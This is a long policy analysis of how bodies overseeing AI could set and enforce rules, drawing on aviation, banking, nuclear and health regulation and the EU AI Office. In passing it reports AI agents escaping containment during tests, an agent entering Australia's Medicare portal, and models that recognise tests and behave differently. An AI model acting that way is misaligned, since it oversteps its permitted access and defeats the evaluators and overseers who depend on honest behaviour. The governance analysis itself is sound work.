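Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that worked one winter may protect poorly the next. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore convenes experts every February to recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next season and every September for the southern hemisphere's (WHO, *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2026). They meet this early because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine.

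On 27 February 2026 WHO announced its recommended flu vaccine strains for the coming northern hemisphere season. For vaccines grown in eggs, the experts kept the H1N1 strain from WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), the previous September's list for the southern hemisphere, and replaced the H3N2 and B strains. They must make a decision at each scheduled review, but they can decide to change nothing. The regular reviews also let them remove components that are no longer useful. Since September 2023 WHO has advised manufacturers to leave out the B/Yamagata lineage, which no laboratory has confirmed in circulation since March 2020.

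Fixed review dates work badly when the danger changes between reviews. In 2014, a new H3N2 variant spread after the February choice of vaccine strains, and that winter's vaccine cut the risk of influenza serious enough for a doctor's visit in the United States by only about 19%. AI developers release models so often that a body relying on fixed dates alone would need very frequent reviews, which would take up staff time even when nothing had happened.

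### An event: emergency airworthiness directives

On 5 January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of its side. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of the same model with an emergency airworthiness directive.

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, repair or change the operation of a type of aircraft. The FAA may issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. In an emergency, it skips the usual public comment period and sends the order directly to operators, who must obey it on receipt. On 24 January 2024, the agency approved a procedure for inspecting and securing the door-plug panels on the grounded Boeing 737 MAX 9, and airlines began flying the aircraft again that week.

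The FAA could act without knowing how often panels blow out because one failure had revealed a fault, and there was reason to expect the same fault in other aircraft of that design. This reasoning should apply well to AI because copies of a model have identical weights, although the safeguards around the model differ between products. When an incident reveals a weakness that other deployed systems probably share, a rule could require the body to decide within a set number of days whether to act on all of them. This would need someone with authority to issue orders quickly, and few AI bodies have such a person.

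### A measured threshold: capital buffers for banks and for AI

After the 2008 financial crisis, banking regulators agreed that banks must build up a buffer of extra capital during credit booms. As a reference, they use the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, is above its long-run trend. The recommended buffer starts to rise when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. National authorities make the final decision and must explain it. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase but can cut the buffer immediately, as the Bank of England did in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

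*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the AI systems that laboratories use internally. ("Macro-prudential" regulation addresses risks that build up across a whole sector.) A Capability Surge Index would trigger changes to the rules. It would draw on the recent growth of a risk measure summed over the most important laboratories, any results that cross danger levels declared in advance, and the rate at which scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Safety requirements would tighten for every large laboratory when the index surged and relax in calmer periods. A public coordinator would have to respond openly to the index but could depart from it, which Mehta calls "guided discretion". A single dangerous test result could tighten controls immediately.

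The risk measure, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the leading system in the sector. Mehta uses the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. But because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the coordinator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the agent above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, which it would not have reached with the lower scores.

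The next check in the example is how well the laboratory has tested the agent. The laboratory's 1,680 hours of red teaming count as only 588 after a reduction for testers who lack independence or full access, and the minimum is 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for behaving safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The laboratory must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its ability to write to production systems, stop extending it to new users and commission an independent evaluation.

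Mehta's index has a flaw that the worked example does not show. Autonomy and reach are relative scores, so if every laboratory's systems became twice as autonomous in one year, the scores would stay the same. Compute is an absolute figure, but raw compute misses better algorithms, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Unless the figure also counted algorithmic improvements, the main input could barely change during a year of rapid progress, and the index would depend on the two relative scores. Scoring autonomy against a fixed scale would remove part of the problem.

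Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several places. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there are no equivalent accounts for AI capability. Markets continuously reprice a bank's risk, but not the risk of a laboratory's internal models. Central banks can rescue a banking system after its buffers fail, but nobody can do the equivalent once a harmful AI system has spread. Banks also gamed their risk calculations until regulators barred results below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta would adopt similar safeguards for AI through standard scoring tables, audits and penalties, and would test the measures in exercises before anyone relied on them.

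### A rule for deciding

Suppose a body is considering a stricter rule for one type of AI system. Let p be the chance that a system causes severe harm in a given year, e the share of that harm the change would avert, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the yearly cost of the change per system. The body should tighten the rule if

p × e × L > C

A rule change is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent each year, per system, exceeds its yearly cost per system. Suppose the loss is $1 billion, the property damage at which Californian law calls a risk catastrophic, and the change would avert half of the harm at a cost of $2 million a year per system. The change breaks even when the yearly chance of the loss is $2 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion), or 0.4%. At a yearly chance of 1%, it prevents an expected $5 million of harm and is worth making. At 0.1%, it prevents only $500,000, and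 the body that sets the rule should look for something cheaper.

The number of systems doesn't affect the answer, because it multiplies both sides. L can include deaths, converted to dollars. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so 50 deaths would count as roughly $650 million. C has to include the cost of compliance, the benefits people lose when a product arrives late, and any harm the rule itself causes. The formula also works for loosening a rule, with e as the share of harm that the existing rule prevents. The body should relax the rule if the expected harm from doing so is smaller than the saving.

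### What a clean record proves

Companies that oppose a stricter rule often point out that nothing terrible has happened. Suppose a company's kind of system has run for 500 system-years (100 systems for five years, say) without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe per system is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, or 0.6%, which is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate. This bound is above the break-even rate of 0.4%, so the record cannot rule out that the stricter rule is worth having.

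Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the upper bound is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators rely on it when a feared side effect has not appeared in trials. The table applies it to several rules that would each avert half the harm.

| Loss if harm occurs | Yearly cost per system | Break-even p | Clean system-years needed for the bound to reach break-even |
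|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 2% | 150 |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 0.4% | 750 |
| $10 billion | $2 million | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| $1 billion | $50,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The worse the possible loss, or the cheaper the rule, the longer a clean record has to be before it counts against acting.

The record is still evidence that p is low. If p were 0.4%, a clean run of 500 system-years would happen about 13% of the time, and if p were 0.1%, about 61% of the time. Someone who initially thought those two values equally likely should now favour the lower one by more than four to one. The upper bound is not an estimate of the true rate. After 50 clean system-years it is 6%, so a body that used it as the value of p would find nearly every new system intolerable just because it was new.

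The calculation makes the safety record look better than it is in two ways. It assumes that the system-years are independent, but if five models power all 500 systems, a fault in one model could appear in a hundred systems at once. It also assumes that the risk stays the same, although later models are more capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares AI incidents to financial returns, where past performance may be a poor guide to the future. Before they accept a count of zero harms, reviewers of drug trials ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends. The search for harm from AI is often not thorough. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal.

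### Estimating disasters from near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem in the 1970s. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to count, so in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, it began to estimate their frequency from lesser events. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme asks how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

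1. Operators must by law report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns, and now file between 100 and 200 such reports a year.
2. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discards about 85% of them.
3. An NRC analyst examines the rest, and checks whether other equipment at the plant was out of action at the same time.
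4. For the serious cases, the analyst enters what happened into a computer model of that plant and calculates the probability that it would have led to core damage.
5. A colleague checks the analysis, the operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor, and the NRC publishes the result.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, as an important precursor at one in 10,000, and as a significant one at one in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. The threshold is higher for some shutdowns. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 had a probability of six in a million, below that plant's threshold of about 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

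This example uses invented numbers to illustrate step 4. A storm cuts a plant's outside power, and two emergency generators should start, each with a 3% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 45 in a million, which makes the storm a precursor. If one generator is already under repair, the probability rises to 0.03 × 0.05, or 1.5 in 1,000, and the storm becomes a significant precursor. The plant suffers no damage in either case, so the two events would look the same in a record of actual harm.

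For the programme's first report, in 1982, analysts screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. With about 70 American reactors then operating, that meant one every three to eight years, a much higher rate than earlier studies had suggested. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) gave the agency's licensing boards an early official estimate of e, telling them that changes the agency had already ordered after Three Mile Island and other events should remove about 85% of this risk.

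The next report, on 1980 and 1981, put the rate at 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. He also warns against inferring long-term trends from the reports, because the programme kept changing its criteria and models.

The programme has since become routine. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 events from those reports, and the NRC identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection. The agency found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of near misses would have hidden this, because it gives a faulty valve the same weight as an event that nearly exhausted a plant's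 defences.

### What AI would need to copy the method

Sattison lists what a precursor programme needs, and AI lacks most of it. Nuclear operators have to report events, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant, so an operator that hid one would probably be caught. AI developers have no general duty to report near misses and no government inspectors on site.

The larger gap is in modeling how accidents happen. A reactor has known components, so engineers can draw the sequences of failures that end in core damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that frontier AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings, so nobody can list their failures in advance. Good data on safeguards is also scarce. The NRC's analysts could count how often emergency generators failed to start, while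 developers have little evidence of how often a monitor misses a misbehaving agent. Unlike generators, AI safeguards also face people who adapt to get around them. Sattison wants criteria that stay the same for years, which is difficult when AI systems change every few months.

The NRC, however, began with crude models. Sattison recalls that the first version used two generic sets of diagrams, one for each American reactor type, and only four kinds of starting event. The programme added detail over the next two decades. An AI body could start with one sequence, such as an agent leaving the environment it is supposed to work in. For this to cause severe harm, the controls must fail to contain the agent, monitoring must miss it, and it must reach a system where it can do serious damage. In the Medicare case the first two barriers failed, but the harm was slight because the agent found only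 statistics and file names. An analyst would then estimate how often an agent that got that far would have reached a hospital's live systems instead.

The first risk estimates would be rough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the nuclear industry's method to systems without a history of failures. According to Jackson and colleagues, it produces broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind each. For harms that analysts have not imagined, *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and another independently estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. Even broad bands would let a body rank its near misses and decide which to investigate first.

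### If the inputs are guesses

The most common objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows p, e or L, and there is good evidence for it. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best methods of AI risk modelling, even though the EU's code of practice calls for companies to use the "state of the art". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the evidence on how well controls work as severely limited, so e is uncertain too.

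Nuclear power experts had far better data and still disagreed. The preface to the 1982 report warned that its estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. An industry review, summarised in NRC (1983), judged it 30 times too high. However, the reviewers had added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, and had credited safety improvements made after the accidents, both of which lowered their figure. The simplest way to turn precursors into a rate, adding up their probabilities, also tends in theory to overstate the rate, according to *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*.

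The formula can settle some decisions even when its inputs are guesses. Suppose experts agree only that p is between 0.05% and 5%, that a change would avert between 20% and 80% of the harm, and that the loss would be $1 billion to $10 billion. The expected benefit per system is then between $100,000 and $400 million a year. The formula cannot settle whether to adopt a rule that costs $2 million, because that cost falls inside the range. But an automatic search of agents' logs that costs $50,000 a year is worth requiring even at the lowest estimate. A body can therefore adopt cheap measures on weak evidence and spend its time debating the expensive ones.

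When the cost falls within the range, people can at least use the break-even figure to identify what they disagree about. An opponent of the $2 million rule has to argue that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.4%, or that the rule would do less than its supporters think, and others can then ask for the evidence. Companies hold much of that evidence, which is a reason to adopt Mehta's practice of assuming the worse end of the range when a company withholds information. Otherwise, withholding information would make a company's systems look safer.

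The formula is least reliable when L has no obvious limit. If a body counts human extinction as a loss of a thousand trillion dollars, almost any restriction passes, however unlikely the scenario. Jackson and colleagues describe a different tradition, drawn from the chemical and biological weapons treaties, that treats some risks as intolerable and forbids them without weighing the cost. A legislature could write a short list of such prohibitions, and the body could apply the formula to everything else.

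### Measures that lapse unless confirmed

When the evidence is suggestive but thin, a body can adopt a measure that expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The International Health Regulations take this approach to epidemics. When WHO's director-general declares an international emergency, the resulting temporary recommendations expire after three months unless renewed on the advice of an expert committee. During the Covid-19 emergency, the committee met 15 times between 2020 and 2023, and each time it had to consider whether the recommendations still suited the disease.

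The benefit of a temporary measure comes from what the body learns while it is in force. Suppose that, for the $2 million rule, p is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. A permanent rule gains $3 million a year in the first case and loses $1.5 million in the second, for an average gain of $750,000. If testing during a six-month measure revealed which case was true, the body could keep the rule only in the first case, and the average gain after that would be $1.5 million a year. A temporary measure is worth little without a plan to collect evidence. Its text should name the question to be answered, the tests to be run and the people who will decide.

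Temporary rules can fail by ending before a permanent replacement is ready, or by being renewed until the expiry date is a formality, whatever the merits of the rule. In June 2021 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19. The law expects a permanent standard within six months. The agency had not finished one by December and withdrew most of the emergency standard as the Omicron variant was spreading. In February 2018 US officials placed drugs chemically related to fentanyl under the strictest controls for two years. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

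Companies can try to wait out a temporary rule, just as they can try to wait out a body with an expiry date, particularly if the body responsible for the rule needs their data to confirm it. One remedy is to pause the countdown to the rule's expiry whenever a company is late with that data. To keep renewal from becoming automatic, a legislature could let the body renew a temporary rule once on its own and require whoever has the power to change the permanent rule to approve any longer extension.

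### Vivid events and waiting for proof

A dramatic accident can draw attention away from other risks. Three Mile Island made the precursor programme more urgent, but Sattison thinks it also narrowed the programme, because analysts concentrated on how close other events had come to repeating the accident and neglected which weaknesses occurred most often. The accident also accounted for about half of the core-damage estimate in the 1982 report.

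The FAA resisted this pressure in a harder case. In 1989 a toddler held in a parent's lap died when a United Airlines flight crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and safety investigators pressed for a rule requiring small children to have their own seats. The FAA declined in 2005 because it had calculated that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive instead, causing more deaths on the roads than the rule would prevent in the air.

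One catastrophe should change an estimate less than people tend to expect. If the first came just after 500 system-years without one, the simple estimate of the yearly rate would be about 0.2%, still below the 0.4% break-even, though the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to about 0.95%. A body should react strongly when the event reveals a fault that other systems share, because those systems may be far more likely than average to cause harm. Whether other systems share the fault is a better test than the amount of press coverage. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 because of this kind of risk.

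The FAA had made the opposite mistake with an earlier version of the aircraft. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after automatic software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. That December, an internal analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, although its crew had begun the recommended procedure. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

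The event trigger worked and the FAA had estimated the risk, but its estimate of e, the share of harm that a warning to pilots would avert, was wrong. There was also a sign that its figure for p was too low. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every three years in a fleet of thousands, but the first came within 17 months, when only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but a gap that large should have led the FAA to check the model's assumption that nearly all crews would react correctly. An AI body makes the same kind of assumption when it responds to an incident by warning users or asking developers to add a safeguard. It could require a test of the safeguard within weeks and state in advance what result would lead to a suspension.

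## Powers and independence

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX 9, airlines had to obey. Most bodies that study high-impact AI cannot give orders, so the effect of their findings depends on what others are required to do in response.

### Five steps of power

A body advises when it gives an opinion that the recipient may ignore without explanation. If it can require a public answer, the recipient must say publicly, by a deadline, whether it accepts the advice and why. A formal alert obliges another body to decide whether to use its own legal powers. A body binds when it issues an order that the recipient must obey, and penalises when it punishes disobedience.

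| Power | What the recipient must do | Bodies that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing | India's Technology and Policy Expert Committee; Australia's AI Review Committee; Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Require a public answer | Reply openly, with reasons | US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Issue a formal alert | Decide by a deadline whether to act | EU scientific panel |
| Bind | Obey | European Commission, since August 2026 |
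| Penalise | Pay a fine or accept another punishment | European Commission; Australia's AI safety regulator, if parliament creates it |

The order is only a rough guide to strength. The EU panel can require officials to make a decision within two weeks, but not to explain it publicly. American transport investigators can get a public explanation but cannot start a legal procedure.

Advice sometimes has to pass through more than one body. India's committee, for example, has to persuade the AI Governance and Economic Group, which then has to persuade a sector regulator.

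Australia's AI Review Committee deals with the government's own use of AI. It gives agencies non-binding advice on uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, and on those that agencies consider highly sensitive, novel or complex, according to the government page *About the AI Review Committee*. It can also review an agency's response to a serious AI incident after that response ends, and draw lessons for the rest of government. Few AI bodies have a written mandate to do this. But the agencies remain responsible for managing the risks, and the committee cannot make them adopt its lessons.

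### The EU scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. They may send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

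The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 members, must vote to issue it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the panel has supplied it.
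4. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers to demand documents, test the model or require changes. Before using them it informs the AI Board, where the member states sit.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the panel's recent work and mentions no alerts. The panel could have issued one confidentially, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

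The panel has had influence in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to report every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and the changes they made as a result.

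An alert would have added little there, because the AI Office was already making inquiries. Alerts will matter more when members see a danger that the office has overlooked or prefers to leave alone, but the rules make raising one in that situation harder than necessary. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid. The office may also close an alert without giving reasons, although it must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a company's documents, a request that a third of the members can authorise. Requiring the office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with confidential details removed, would correct this at almost no cost.

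### What the European Commission can order

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers as a sequence. The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel issues an alert, it can test the model itself or appoint panel members to do so, and require access that may include the source code. Finally, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may negotiate first, and can make any promises from the developer legally binding. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

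So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their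 replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act's enforcement powers, the strongest in the world, will not cover the period when a developer knows least about a new model. Only the Parliament and the Council could then close the gap.

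In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. This saves time when a company is willing, and it suits an office with few people. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI by 2030. A legal right to inspect models is also of little use if inspectors cannot tell whether developers' answers are true. Pour Demain later joined two other organisations in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity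 to verify those declarations, including figures on computing power.

### Investigators who do not regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and waterways. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing. The recommendation and the reply are both public, and the reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusing.

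The US National Transportation Safety Board started in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require a safer lock and vents in the cabin floor. The FAA instead accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to fix the problem. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened soon after take-off from Paris. The manufacturer had never made the promised changes to that aircraft, and all 346 people on board died. The following year the board became a separate agency under a law that also required the Secretary of Transportation to respond to its recommendations.

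The strongest argument for keeping investigators separate from regulators is that accidents often expose bad regulation. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA re-examine how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions to failures. An official who had approved the aircraft's design would have found it much harder to make that recommendation. Separation also encourages witnesses to talk, as it does in aviation's confidential reporting system, and American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It also lets investigators say what would have prevented an accident without first deciding whether the remedy is affordable. The regulator makes that decision, and its written reply shows the public where it disagrees with the investigators.

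An objection to bodies that can only make recommendations is that regulators can reply without acting. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended equipment that automatically stops a train whose crew misses a signal. Railways resisted the expense and regulators did not insist. Congress required the equipment only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020, half a century after the first recommendation. The public record clearly showed that the board had been right, but this did not help the people who died in the meantime.

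Making the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations binding would not clearly be an improvement. Its proposed rule on aircraft seats for small children, for example, would have caused more deaths than it prevented, by the FAA's calculation. Investigators who do not have to weigh a measure's drawbacks should be able to require a response from the regulator, but not to impose the measure. The board counts roughly four-fifths of its recommendations as eventually accepted. That is a respectable record, but it may also mean that the board avoids recommending measures it expects the regulator to refuse.

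An AI version would need a deadline shorter than 90 days, perhaps 30 days and a few days for urgent cases, because developers release new models every few months. It would also need somebody with the power to act on the advice. In the United States no agency regulates frontier models, so an investigator could send most of its recommendations only to the companies, which would have no duty to reply.

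Australia plans to combine these roles in an AI safety regulator that would evaluate models for risks and impose significant penalties, according to HeadTopics. A single body can issue an order based on a test result without convincing another agency. But a company's engineers will be careful about what they show an evaluator who can also fine them. If parliament passes the law, it could limit this effect by leaving investigations and routine testing to the country's AI Safety Institute and requiring the regulator to respond publicly to the institute's findings.

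### Power borrowed from export law

The US government has exercised strong power over AI models without a law about them. President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews of new models on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the outcome as a new de facto licensing system.

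Export controls exist to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Because a government may need to stop a shipment within hours, Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual public consultation and the ordinary form of court review. These exemptions also make export controls convenient for stopping an AI model. Defenders of the June action can fairly argue that no other American agency could have acted so fast, and that a government that believed a model was dangerous could not reasonably wait for Congress to pass an AI statute. The power to force a withdrawal is also binding and effective, and most AI bodies have no such power.

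The American approach is less predictable than the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a developer can read in advance which duties apply, what the Commission must do before it can order a withdrawal, and how large a fine may be. A developer who read the American order of 2 June would have concluded that review was voluntary. After 12 June, every developer knew that the government could withdraw a model, but the order still contained no criteria for when it would. This uncertainty matters for investment, and more so for cooperation. A company that voluntarily shows a government evaluator a worrying result must now consider whether another department might use it to take the product off the market. Some companies will keep sharing results, either to stay in favour or because they expect the government to find out anyway, but others may run fewer tests.

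Borrowed powers also carry over the purposes of the law they come from. Export law governs who gets a technology, especially foreigners, so it gives officials a poor basis for acting against a model that mainly endangers Americans, such as a chatbot that worsens mental illness. Since the department that withdrew the models does not write the government's test methods or incident practices, no one was required to use the episode to improve the protocol.

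A government that has to act under an old law can make its use of that law more predictable by publishing what it found, as far as secrecy allows, and what would end the measure. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law, which legislators had not written with chatbots in mind, to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority published its order and a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. Other developers could check their own products against the list.

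### Independence and capture

A body is independent if it can reach and publish a conclusion that the people it depends on dislike. Those people may be the companies it examines or the ministers it serves, and independence from one does not guarantee independence from the other. It has four parts:

- appointment: who chooses the members and senior staff, and who can remove them;
- money: who pays for the body, and who can cut its budget;
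- access to models: whether the body can examine what it needs without the developer's permission;
- freedom to publish: whether anyone can stop or delay its findings.

American law gives the NTSB fairly specific powers and protections for its independence. Investigators can enter an accident site and subpoena records, and the board must make its reports public. Its five members serve fixed terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. When the board asks the president for money, it must send Congress a copy of the request at the same time, so the White House cannot cut the request without Congress knowing. These protections did not prevent the removal of the board's vice chair in 2025.

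Capture occurs when a public body serves the interests of those it oversees. It differs from political control, in which a body serves its minister, although a company with influence over the minister can get the same result that way. Capture seldom requires bribery. Officials may come to see problems as the industry does because they get their information from it, or they may hope to work there later.

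The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore oil drilling in the United States until 2010, collected large revenues from the same industry whose safety it oversaw. That year the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in its Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and meals from oil companies. One inspector had checked a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. The report came out weeks after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed eleven workers, and the government soon split the agency to separate revenue collection from safety enforcement.

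Capture is hard to prove from a single decision, because a lenient ruling may be correct. The four parts of independence are easier to check, but they show only how much pressure a body could resist, not whether anyone has applied it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Because the institute has no statute, ministers choose its leaders and define its work. Rost (2026) makes this one of the main complaints in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six governance arrangements, from sentencing software to companies' own promises, on criteria from political theory. Rost objects that the mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and that ministers made a political decision to drop bias, discrimination and wider social harms from it. If the institute lost political support, nothing would replace it. Counting two shifts slightly overstates the change, since the second mainly formalised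 the first, but Rost is right about who controls the mandate.

Taxpayers fund the institute, so no company can threaten its budget. By comparison, fees from drug companies pay for most of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work on human medicines. But the institute has little financial protection from government, because ministers set its budget and can cut it.

The institute's weakest point is access, because developers can withdraw it at any time. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost rates the arrangement "failing" on whether an outside body has the authority to correct or halt an AI system. Rost acknowledges that a right of access would only partly solve this, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none.

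The institute does better on freedom to publish. Rost credits it with more transparency than any voluntary regime, citing its evaluation reports, its testing software and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No law protects this freedom. The institute's warning about AI companies' reliance on AI became public because the Prime Minister asked for its release. It is not yet known whether the institute could publish something that a minister wanted to keep quiet. In June, US officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments.

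The government has never presented the institute as a regulator. When it launched the institute in November 2023, it said that the institute was not one and would not determine government regulation. Supporters can reasonably argue that Rost's test is the wrong one, since the NTSB cannot ground aircraft either and nobody considers it a failure. They can also argue that developers might have been less candid during the institute's tests of unreleased models if it had been able to block a release. The recent warning partly supports Peter Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change, because it concerned the control of increasingly capable systems, the kind of danger the institute's founders had in mind. Researchers who work on bias and discrimination, however, received no such reassurance.

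This defence holds as long as companies cooperate and the government listens. The comparison with the NTSB is also limited because the NTSB can subpoena evidence and the FAA must respond to its recommendations, while the institute has neither protection. Even without a new access power, ministers could have the institute publish a list of the models it asked to test, with the date of each request and the company's answer, so that any refusal would be public.

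Rost warns that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, and that six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because models become more capable or because governments happened to build weaker institutions for the most capable ones. The distinction matters for anyone designing a body, because legislators can repair a weak institution, but even a strong one would fail to oversee a model that hides its abilities.

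### Who understands frontier models

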